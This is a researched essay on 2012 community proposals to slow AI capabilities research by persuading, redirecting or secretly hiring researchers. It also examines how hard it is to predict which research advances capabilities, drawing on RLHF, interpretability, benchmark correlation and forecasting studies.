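# Steering AI researchers away from capabilities work: persuasion, career change, secret hiring and publicity

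## What was proposed in 2012, and why?

Advocates of steering artificial intelligence (AI) researchers away from capabilities work aim to reduce the dangers of AI by persuading researchers to change topic or career, to keep their results private, or never to enter the field. In April 2012, Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, posted an early list of such measures on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place.

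Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. A single project can be both. Much of the 2012 discussion concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, a system well beyond that level.

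### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

The discussion centred on the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director in 2012, and the introduction to Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, describes it as a non-profit research institute studying AGI safety. The people around it had at first wanted to build a superhuman AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, published documents on how to design one from 1998 to 2002, and the project included a new programming language, Flare. By 2012 the goal was a superintelligence that shares human values, which the community called Friendly AI. A forum reader joked about the change of emphasis under Wei Dai's post, saying that the organisation was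 really the Singularity Institute against Artificial Intelligence.

MIRI was very small in 2013. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy's record of a strategy discussion with MIRI staff, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), describes three people, including Muehlhauser, handling administration, workshops, outreach, trial grant applications, the website and contact with technical people. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook.

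LessWrong itself was larger, with over 13,000 users, many of them programmers, according to a participant in a 2012 thread. Another participant guessed that about 10,000 researchers worked in AI-related fields worldwide. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a forum post that came out of an evening of brainstorming at a community camp, started from the premise that very few AI researchers took safety seriously. Wei Dai was a little more hopeful and thought that at least some mainstream researchers already took the institute seriously. Another reader had the impression that the number of younger researchers who did so had grown substantially in recent years.

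Wei Dai's background was outside AI. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* begins with cryptography mailing lists in 1994 and includes b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic money that the bitcoin white paper later cited. On LessWrong he was known for updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that he introduced there in 2009.

### The argument of 12 April 2012

On 11 April Wei Dai posted *against "AI risk"*, asking why the institute and the forum concentrated on a single scenario, an AI that rapidly improves itself and destroys civilisation. He named several neglected alternatives, including biological and nanotechnological disasters, highly destructive war, and the spread of bad philosophies that override human values. He also worried that the narrow focus could make the group look like a doomsday cult. In a comment below the post he gave another reason to dislike the phrase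 "AI risk", and the next day he expanded that comment into *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012).

Wei Dai wrote that the word "risk" suggests a small chance of something bad happening suddenly, and invites comparison with an asteroid strike or a physics experiment gone wrong. A researcher who thinks of the danger this way will ask whether his own project might destroy the Earth, conclude (probably correctly) that it will not, and carry on. Dai opened the post with Stuart Armstrong's parody of this attitude, in which a typical AI researcher calls the whole subject fascinating, notes that his own work has no chance of producing a superintelligence, and wishes the worrier good luck.

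He argued that humanity must eventually either build a superintelligence that shares its values or become one, and that this seems very difficult. Progress in AI brings the deadline for a solution nearer, because a superintelligence that arrives before the solution will leave people stuck with a much worse future than they could have had, even if it does not kill them. He concluded that any progress that brings the deadline nearer without contributing to the solution is bad. On this argument, the harm comes from many pieces of ordinary research that each use up a little of the available time, so no particular project has to be dangerous.

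Let *D* be the date when someone becomes able to build a superintelligence, and *S* the date when people know how to give it human values. A good outcome requires *S* to come before *D*. If a project brings *D* forward by *d* months and *S* forward by *s* months, the safety margin, meaning the time from *S* to *D*, changes by *s* − *d* months. Wei Dai condemned projects for which *s* is zero and *d* is above zero. If a project advances both dates, his argument alone is not enough to judge it. One also has to estimate *s* and *d*, which is hard to do in advance.

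The same comparison underlies differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its supporters need not want less technology overall. They can pursue it by accelerating safety research, slowing capabilities research, or both. A contributor to *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* (2012), another LessWrong thread, summed up the institute's position similarly, saying that research on friendliness should outpace research on general-purpose AI. Wei Dai's list concentrates on slowing capabilities research.

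In the comments on the 11 April post, one reader said that he could write a theorem-proving program that would far exceed human ability given enough computing time, share none of his values, and still do nothing in the real world. Wei Dai replied that this was the same trap again, because somebody else could use ideas from the design to build a system that does act on the world.

Wei Dai also wanted an argument with fewer assumptions. People who warned about AI usually relied on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, or on the claim that a superintelligence can have any goals, which the forum called orthogonality. Wei Dai thought debates about these ideas were largely irrelevant to how serious the problem is. He said that a critic who denied its importance would have to argue that even a modest superintelligence is impossible, that the future will turn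 out close to the best possible if everyone pursues their own research, or that people do not care much about the far future and distant strangers. One reader called this a false dilemma, because someone might believe that superintelligence cannot arise quickly, or that humans will enhance their own intelligence first. Wei Dai replied that he had not meant the list to be complete. Another participant pointed out that human enhancement would not remove the problem, since people who enhance their minds do not automatically keep their present values.

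That participant agreed that there should be a more general argument, but thought it would be harder to make convincing and preferred to start with the strongest specific one, that an AI indifferent to humans would pose a high risk. Wei Dai, again concerned about the audience, thought a claim as sweeping as "orthogonality" might lead AI researchers to dismiss the whole case, so he recommended a weaker version and several independent lines of argument.

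A reader asked whether "AI progress" included statistics, machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars or speech recognition, and where the natural boundary lay. Wei Dai conceded that he saw no natural boundary. The argument extended even to computer hardware, which few people would classify as AI, so anyone criticized could ask why they had been singled out. Wei Dai did not know what to do about this.

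### The five proposals

The list itself appeared in the comments, in answer to a practical question. Suppose, a reader wrote, that the argument reaches a typical AI researcher and he accepts it. What should he do next? The reader thought it absurd to expect such a person to leave his field for work on the foundations of value. He might switch topics within AI, but the field rewards impressive demonstrations, and a researcher who avoids them will end up in a less prestigious job with less influence over the best students. Wei Dai replied with five ideas:

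1. Persuade more AI researchers to lend their credibility to the argument against AI progress, and to back whatever projects the group chooses in pursuit of a good outcome.
2. Convince the most promising researchers, above all the young ones, to take up other careers.
3. Hire the most promising researchers to work in secret.
4. Take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers.
5. Publicise the argument widely enough that the most promising people never enter AI.

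Recruiting researchers as allies was meant to give the group credibility. Another commenter had told the group that it needed "street cred" and should earn it by publishing recognised AI work. Wei Dai objected that the published work would itself advance AI. He preferred to bring better arguments to researchers who were already sympathetic and let them vouch for the group's case to their colleagues.

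The proposals on careers, secret hiring and publicity all concern "the most promising" researchers. The wording implies that a fairly small number of people account for much of the field's progress, and that a small group of advocates could therefore make a difference by reaching only them. Persuading someone to change career removes their future contributions from the field. Publicity was supposed to have the same effect earlier, before a talented student has worked in AI for years and has a reason to defend it.

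Wei Dai proposed secret hiring for extremely promising researchers who accept the argument but do not want to give up their life's work. An employer who shared their concerns could let them continue and keep the results out of the public domain. He added that this would make it possible to activate "suitable contingency plans as needed", but did not say what these were. He gave this explanation after some readers took him to mean that a small hidden team should beat the rest of the world to AGI, which one of them summarised as nine people and a brain in a box in a basement. He said that he had not meant to endorse that, and referred readers to his July 2011 essay, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, for his views on where the main effort should go.

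He wrote only the one line about funders and policy makers. A contributor to the brainstorming thread, who admitted to never having worked in academia, gave a fuller rationale. The contributor argued that each grantmaker decides on the work of many researchers, so persuading one grantmaker affects more research than persuading one researcher. The contributor added that grantmakers have less personal stake in the research than the people who do it, and more reason to ask whether it benefits society.

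Wei Dai did not expect anyone to stop AI progress, but he hoped "to slow it down some". When a reader asked whether he had risked anything himself, he said he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory and had argued against publishing such papers, although he would have liked to see his name and ideas in print.

The list did not satisfy the person whose question had prompted it. He wanted researchers who come to believe that their work contributes to harm to have what he called a line of retreat, a way to act on that belief without discarding their skills or ending their careers. Wei Dai admitted that he had completely missed the point and said the problem seemed hard.

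### Additions later in 2012

In June 2012, Muehlhauser discussed persuading researchers in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, part of a series on how donors could "purchase" reductions in AI risk. He reported that the institute was studying scientists who had stopped research they came to see as dangerous, or who had moved into advocacy or ethics for similar reasons. The early examples were Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before the war ended; Paul Berg, who joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA; and Michael Michaud, who resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because he was concerned about the safety of making contact. The institute wanted to learn what moves a scientist from worry to action so that it could apply the lesson to AI.

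In the meantime, Muehlhauser proposed talking with AGI researchers and giving them introductory papers to read. He wanted to reach highly competent people close to the relevant work, and he named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for computer simulations of brain tissue. He had already begun to hold such conversations in public. His dialogue with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, opens with a list of statements on which Muehlhauser had agreed with two other AGI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang. One commenter supported the outreach, arguing that Google was much more likely than the institute to develop powerful AI. Another advised the institute to focus on the few most sympathetic researchers, learn from them, and ask them how to persuade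 the rest.

The brainstorming thread that followed Muehlhauser's series also produced proposals less demanding for researchers than a career change. The institute could publish research guidelines, on the theory that people will change direction more readily than they will quit. Whoever wrote them would need to understand every major front of AI research well enough to judge its relevance to friendliness, and would have to decide whether to name the dangerous lines of work or leave them out. Other contributors suggested hiring a well-known AI researcher openly, to raise the institute's standing, or asking several to sign a petition. One contributor proposed government regulation with official audits, and thought a "safe AI" certificate might become a condition for some grants even if its standards could not guarantee safety.

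A business deal prompted the most anxious of the threads, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* (2012). Vicarious, a start-up with ambitions in general AI, had raised $15 million from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, and Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, who was also a donor to the Singularity Institute. The person who started the thread imagined that the deal would set off $450 million of similar investment over ten years, a third of which would pay for basic capabilities research. At $100,000 per person-year, that third would fund about 1,500 person-years of work. He asked whether anyone could change how the public saw such projects, or reduce the number of capable researchers.

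One participant replied that if 10,000 people worked in AI-related fields, they already supplied 10,000 person-years every year, and that the total to date was probably closer to 150,000. In this participant's view, the new companies would matter only if their work was far more productive than academic research, and a hundredfold difference seemed implausible. Another participant objected that most work in AI-related fields had little to do with AGI, so the comparison understated the danger.

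People in this thread suggested measures that went well beyond influencing individual researchers. One prolific contributor wanted to persuade programmers to refuse work on unsafe AGI, reasoning that their skills were in such demand that they could easily find other jobs. The contributor also proposed a confidential hotline to help programmers judge whether a project was unsafe, a union to press companies to admit outside inspectors, street performances to alert the public, and a pledge by open-source programmers to build a free and safer competitor to any company that neglected precautions. Some participants raised the possibility of sabotaging AGI projects, but most of those who replied rejected it as wrong, futile or ruinous for the community. Another proposal was to patent every conceivable AGI design and withhold permission to use it until someone could assure its safety. The person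 who suggested this acknowledged that patents expire, that some governments would ignore them, and that each application would publish the ideas the plan was meant to keep out of use.

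## Can anyone tell in advance which research will advance capabilities?

Each of Wei Dai's five proposals requires someone to judge which research brings the deadline nearer. An advocate who asks a researcher to change topics must know which topics are safer, and an employer who wants to hire the most promising researchers must be able to identify them. Readers of *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* raised two objections to this in April 2012.

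One reader thought that some AI topics were more likely than others to advance capabilities, but that it was "difficult to tell in advance" which ones. Another asked where AI progress begins and ends, and Wei Dai conceded that it has no natural boundary. A reader replied that the group could choose an arbitrary boundary and defend it, as people who fear a slippery slope often do. Nobody in the thread suggested where to draw it.

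Advocates would have needed forecasts even if they had agreed on a boundary. A boundary around machine learning, for example, would have included many projects that contributed little to AGI and excluded some work that contributed a great deal, such as the design of faster chips.

### Predictions from 2012

*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, which Muehlhauser wrote in June 2012, named three researchers: Shane Legg, Markram and Tenenbaum. Legg turned out to be an excellent choice. Google bought his company, DeepMind, in 2014. Its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016, and the company, now Google DeepMind, develops Google's Gemini models. Markram later launched the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, and Tenenbaum kept studying how people learn. Neither line of work was a main source of the language models that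 later drove progress in AI.

These names are weak evidence of foresight. Muehlhauser gave them as examples and did not claim the list was complete. Legg was also easy to spot, because DeepMind's stated aim was to build general intelligence.

In 2012, a campaign aimed at people who said they were building AGI would have missed both the image-recognition research that led much of the field to take up deep neural networks and the hardware that made it practical. That autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. They had trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games. A program passed on an image if the correct label was among its five best guesses. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Sutskever later co-founded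 OpenAI.

Participants in the 2012 thread about the start-up Vicarious, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, disagreed about whether machine learning mattered for AGI. One saw little overlap between the two and thought AIXI was closer to AGI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every program that might be producing its observations. Another expected AIXI to have little practical value and thought machine learning was uncovering general ways of learning and reasoning. A third, who had studied machine learning as an undergraduate, replied that most of the effort in a typical project went into preparing the data in specialised ways that would be useless for any other kind of data.

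Deep learning later removed much of that specialised preparation, because a deep network learns which features of the raw data are useful. The participant who preferred AIXI might still have chosen Legg, because Legg's doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, invented AIXI. That would have been a good choice for the wrong reason, since DeepMind became known for deep neural networks.

Commenters in the April thread had a similar disagreement. One thought that AI required large teams and many techniques, and cited Watson, the IBM system that ran more than 100 algorithms on each quiz question. Another replied that inductive inference, the part of intelligence that models the world, was only a mathematical problem, and that a good general-purpose data compressor would solve it. Compression is closely tied to prediction. A program that assigns probability *p* to the next symbol can store it in about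 −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. Each commenter was partly right, since language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and training the largest ones takes big teams and enormous amounts of computing. But a reader in 2012 had no reliable way to tell which argument to act on.

Vicarious, whose funding had caused so much alarm, moved into robotics. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought most of it in 2022.

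### A worked example

Even a fairly good judge will wrongly flag many projects if only a few matter. Suppose that 5 of 100 AI projects will matter for capabilities, and that a judge is right 80% of the time about both kinds of project. The judge will correctly flag 4 of the 5 that matter and wrongly flag 19 of the 95 that don't. If advocates persuade all 23 flagged teams to do something else, about five in six of these redirections will be wasted.

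More generally, let *p* be the share of projects that matter and *a* the judge's accuracy. The share of flagged projects that matter is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

For half of the redirections to be worthwhile, the judge's accuracy (*a*) must equal 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of projects that are important. If 5 projects in 100 are important, the judge would have to be right 95% of the time.

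The judge is still much better than chance. An advocate who approached teams at random would find an important project 5% of the time, compared with 17% for one who used the judge's list. If the advocate only wants a conversation, the list is useful and its mistakes do little harm. The mistakes do much more harm if each flagged researcher gives up a career, especially if some of the 19 harmless projects would have been good for safety or for society.

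The example also treats the 5 important projects as equal. If one of them will produce most of the progress, the judge has a one-in-five chance of missing it, and identifying the other four will not make up for that.

### Capability externalities

Safety research can also advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these side effects capabilities externalities and gives examples. Training a model to follow users' preferences can make it more capable, depending on the preferences, since people generally prefer competent help. Making a model more truthful can involve making it more accurate, which is an ordinary goal of capabilities research. The paper recommends working on narrower properties, such as honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and reporting effects on capabilities alongside effects on safety.

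Some researchers have tried to estimate the externalities of their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, includes a questionnaire on the balance between safety and capabilities in its appendix. The stated hope is that the work will help AI systems with tasks that are hard to specify, including safety research itself, but the paper also acknowledges that better models of human preferences may lead to more capable systems and bring forward the danger from advanced AI. The experiments used only small simulated control tasks. Answers like this identify a possible side effect but do not estimate its size, which is needed to compare *s* and *d*.

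#### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people to choose the better of two outputs, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the main model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted a way to give an AI goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models and used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

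In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He started from the view that the simplest plausible ways to make AI safe rely on humans evaluating what it does. He wrote that safety researchers should judge RLHF research by whether it addresses real problems of alignment (making an AI pursue the goals people intend), and he did not claim that all of it is beneficial. He also thought that RLHF mattered little commercially, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers and could fix the most obvious faults by other means.

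A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled by this last claim. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of additional investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

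Christiano thought the critic was giving too much weight to a single event. Later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he pointed out that the shares of AI investment credited to different causes have to add up to 100%, and that language models were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars. The critic replied that the boom had not been inevitable, because no one else had produced a similar success in the long period between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Another reply was that the underlying model had also improved considerably over that period.

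The critic's $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. The evidence that RLHF made models more useful is better. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human demonstrations and RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That result supports the critic's view that RLHF was commercially important, but it does not show how much of the later investment would have happened without it.

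Defenders of safety work that also advances capabilities argue more generally that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total. Critics respond that if other people would soon have developed RLHF, the safety researchers did little harm but also deserve little credit for its benefits, and if nobody else would have developed it, they are responsible for both the harm and the benefits.

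In 2017, anyone sorting projects by topic and motive would have classed RLHF as safety research. More than five years later, informed people with access to the same history still disagreed by billions of dollars about its effect on capabilities. This disagreement makes it hard to judge forecasters as well as to forecast, because the people scoring the predictions would not agree on the correct answer.

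#### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. They hope to find out, for example, whether a model is being deceptive. Engineers can use the same knowledge to learn why one network works better than another, so safety researchers disagree about whether to publish all of it.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, then used a small test of this ability to study why a rival type of network was worse at modelling language. They designed a new component that passed the test. Anthropic's research had helped people with no particular safety purpose improve an architecture.

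Supporters of publication reply that such cases are uncommon and that most interpretability findings are little use for training a larger model. They also argue that a small field needs newcomers and outside criticism, and that both depend on publication. Those who favour caution answer that the findings that explain the most about networks are also the most likely to help people build better ones. Some would share such findings only with trusted colleagues. Neither side can easily measure how much published work has sped up AI.

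Research can also have side effects unrelated to its technical content. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper about reading and controlling what a model represents internally, says in its safety questionnaire that progress of this kind might make people less worried about deceptive AI. Developers or countries might then compete more intensely. Predicting this effect requires forecasting how companies and governments will react to the research as well as what the research will find.

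### Measuring the overlap between safety and capabilities

Another approach is to measure how closely safety and capabilities go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for many of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers used to measure safety. They ran 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, on 26 chat models and 27 base models. They then gave each model a capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that differs most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in test results among chat models and 78% among base models.

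They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that they are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers scored every benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low. They found, among others, these correlations for chat models:

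| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
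| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

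Small differences in measurement could change whether a test tracked capabilities. The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error both test whether a model's confidence is justified. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error. The Brier score improves whenever a model gives more correct answers with confidence, even if its calibration stays the same. Among tests of resistance to hostile inputs, older ones that use misleading or altered text tracked capabilities, while those that use jailbreaks did not, although people had made much the same arguments for both.

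The researchers took this as evidence that it is hard to predict which benchmarks are independent of capabilities. They did not ask anyone to predict the results in advance, so the study does not measure how well people can do this. It also shows only that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests. Improving one of those scores does not necessarily make models more capable, although the overlap is a reason to check. One of the tests they criticised, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, had a 77.7% correlation with capabilities. Its creators intended it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of capability.

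A researcher can use this method once models and tests exist, for example to decide whether to continue with a line of work. It helps much less with Wei Dai's proposals, which required deciding whom to approach before the research had produced anything to measure.

### Where the large gains came from

Studies of past progress suggest another reason why important research is hard to recognise early. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

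Researchers removed one improvement at a time from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so someone who had assessed each improvement separately would have overestimated their combined effect.

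The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They estimated a 77-fold gain, approximately, at the largest scale of 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation.

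The reason is that a model's error tends to fall as a power of the computation *C* that developers spend on training. Suppose that, after subtracting the error that no model can avoid, the old method has error *AC*^(−*α*) and the new one *BC*^(−*β*), with *β* greater than *α*. The new method can match the old one using *C*/*f* units of computation, where

*f* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

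Because *β* is greater than *α*, the efficiency gain *f* rises with the amount of computation, *C*. For example, if 1 − *α*/*β* were 0.2, an invention that doubled efficiency in a small experiment would make a training run with 100,000 times as much computation 20 times more efficient. An invention can even improve a large model while making a small one worse.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of 2023 and accounted for a total 3,360-fold gain. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7. These two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The researchers warn that the importance of such inventions may not be visible until someone spends heavily on computing.

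Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They did not run experiments on training data, and their total is smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The two studies also differ on the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited it with about 20% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues credited it with 72%. Both percentages are less certain than the general finding that a few inventions mattered far more than the rest, and mattered most at large scale.

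If that finding is right, the worked example understates how hard the judge's task is. The judge would be more likely to misjudge the most important projects, because they can look ordinary in small, early experiments. The concentration of progress in a few inventions partly supports Wei Dai's interest in "the most promising" researchers, but only if advocates can identify the right people before the inventions are proven.

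### Is prediction better now?

Researchers have recently begun to test whether people or language models can predict the results of AI research. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas, each from a single conference paper that had compared the two on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. Forecasters had to pick the winner from descriptions of the two ideas, without seeing the results.

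The human forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing, who judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate person on each topic afterwards, the figure rose only to 60%. The experts agreed with the majority about three-quarters of the time, so they shared many of their mistakes. For example, they were often wrong about ideas with impressive mathematics that did not work.

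Commercial language models also performed at about chance. The researchers then trained one of them, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It judged 77% of 1,585 pairs correctly, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. It scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs the experts had judged.

The results on the small samples are less certain. On the 45 pairs, the system got seven more right than the experts did. The researchers also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which it could not have read about, and it got 21 right. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%, a range that includes chance. The 77% figure is based on far more data, but that data comes from ideas good enough to appear in published papers.

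Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. They made 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI systems. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. The main test used ideas that were not in the training data but came from the same years. The result therefore shows that the model can judge unfamiliar ideas, but is weaker evidence that it can forecast future research.

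Other recent studies set harder tasks. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and predicted whether each would reach a target the models had set. Many of the proposals were sound and new. However, even after doing their own reading and searching, the models did not forecast measurably better than a judge that had seen only the paper and the experimental plans. The study had no human comparison and ran each condition only once. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asks models to predict the numerical results of 288 ideas, which is harder than choosing the better of two.

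In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 98,000 recent AI papers to build a set of forecasting tasks, and combined several models to simulate a year of future research across the whole field. The simulated papers were less varied and less original than those people actually wrote in that period. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to anticipate a breakthrough like the transformer, since the most important ideas may be unlike those that came before.

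All these studies measure something narrower than what advocates need to know. A method can win on three benchmarks without affecting the pace of AI, and AlexNet's influence on later research mattered more than the contest it won. In the worked example, a judge with 77% accuracy would flag about 26 projects, of which about 4 would matter. Even this assumes that a forecaster who can choose between two ideas can also pick out the rare important one from a hundred, which nobody has shown.

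Some judgements, however, are easier than they were in 2012. Developers can now estimate how much a model will improve if they train it with more computation, so classing a very large training run as capabilities research takes no special foresight. An advocate today could draw a boundary around such runs, or around the companies that carry them out, with more justification than Wei Dai had for any boundary available to him. This would still leave out most of the early, small-scale research that might produce the next large gain.

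Better forecasting would also help advance capabilities, because forecasts that advocates used to decide which projects to discourage could also help AI companies decide which to fund. Wen and colleagues present their system as a way to speed up AI research by helping people test the most promising ideas first. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, notes that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can save compute by not running it.

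## Can argument change what AI researchers work on?

An AI researcher who hears the case against AI progress may accept it privately, say so in public, or move to different work. Wei Dai wanted some researchers to lend the argument credibility by speaking publicly, but only a change of work would slow AI progress directly. Most of the evidence concerns private acceptance, which a questionnaire can measure in a few minutes. A change of work can take years and usually has several causes.

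### The line of retreat

In the comments on *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, the reader who wanted a line of retreat warned that researchers who act on the argument may lose influence over the best students, which would hurt the cause as well as the researchers. Suppose 10% of professors accept the argument, move to less rewarded topics, and train half as many students as their colleagues. If students generally adopt their supervisors' views, only about 5% of the next generation will accept the argument, and persuasion will have reduced the number of sympathetic researchers in the long run.

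The reader thought the AI community would have to change its mind gradually about which work is important, starting with individuals who expressed their new beliefs in their own research. Others expected outreach to fail because of who was doing it. One said it would look hypocritical to ask everyone else to give up AI while the Singularity Institute developed its own. Another, commenting on *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, described the outreach as propaganda to make competitors slow down.

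### Scientists who stopped or changed course

The Singularity Institute hoped to learn from scientists in other fields who had acted on similar concerns. Muehlhauser described each of his three examples in only a few words, and the scientists' reasons were quite different.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In a 1985 account, he wrote that he left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, which removed his reason for taking part. He had also been disturbed to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Muehlhauser attributed the resignation more generally to the destructive power of nuclear weapons. Rotblat went back to Britain and turned to medical physics. He recalled that some colleagues agreed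 the work should have stopped but stayed because they feared for their careers.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to warn him that the bacteria might escape and spread. Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule this out, and postponed the experiment. In 1974 he led a group that asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of genetic engineering, and a conference the next year replaced the pause with safety rules.

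Berg's case is the most encouraging for advocates, but backing down was easy for him. Pollack objected to one particular experiment, and Berg could continue the rest of his research. The general pause was also temporary. Wei Dai's argument, by contrast, applied to most of a researcher's field, and there was no obvious date when the work could resume.

Michael Michaud was an American diplomat who helped draft international rules on contact with extraterrestrial life. He resigned from a committee on the subject after a dispute over whether to consult widely before sending messages into space. He had no scientific career to lose, so his example is weak evidence of what researchers will give up.

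The institute had also selected people who acted, so it could not tell how often concern leads to action. Thousands of scientists and engineers worked on the Manhattan Project, and historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left it for reasons of conscience. Studying those who shared his doubts but stayed would have been at least as useful.

### Conversations with researchers

Early attempts to find out which arguments worked were informal. In 2013 a speaker from MIRI described giving a talk many times, revising it between audiences, and noting which explanations people responded to best.

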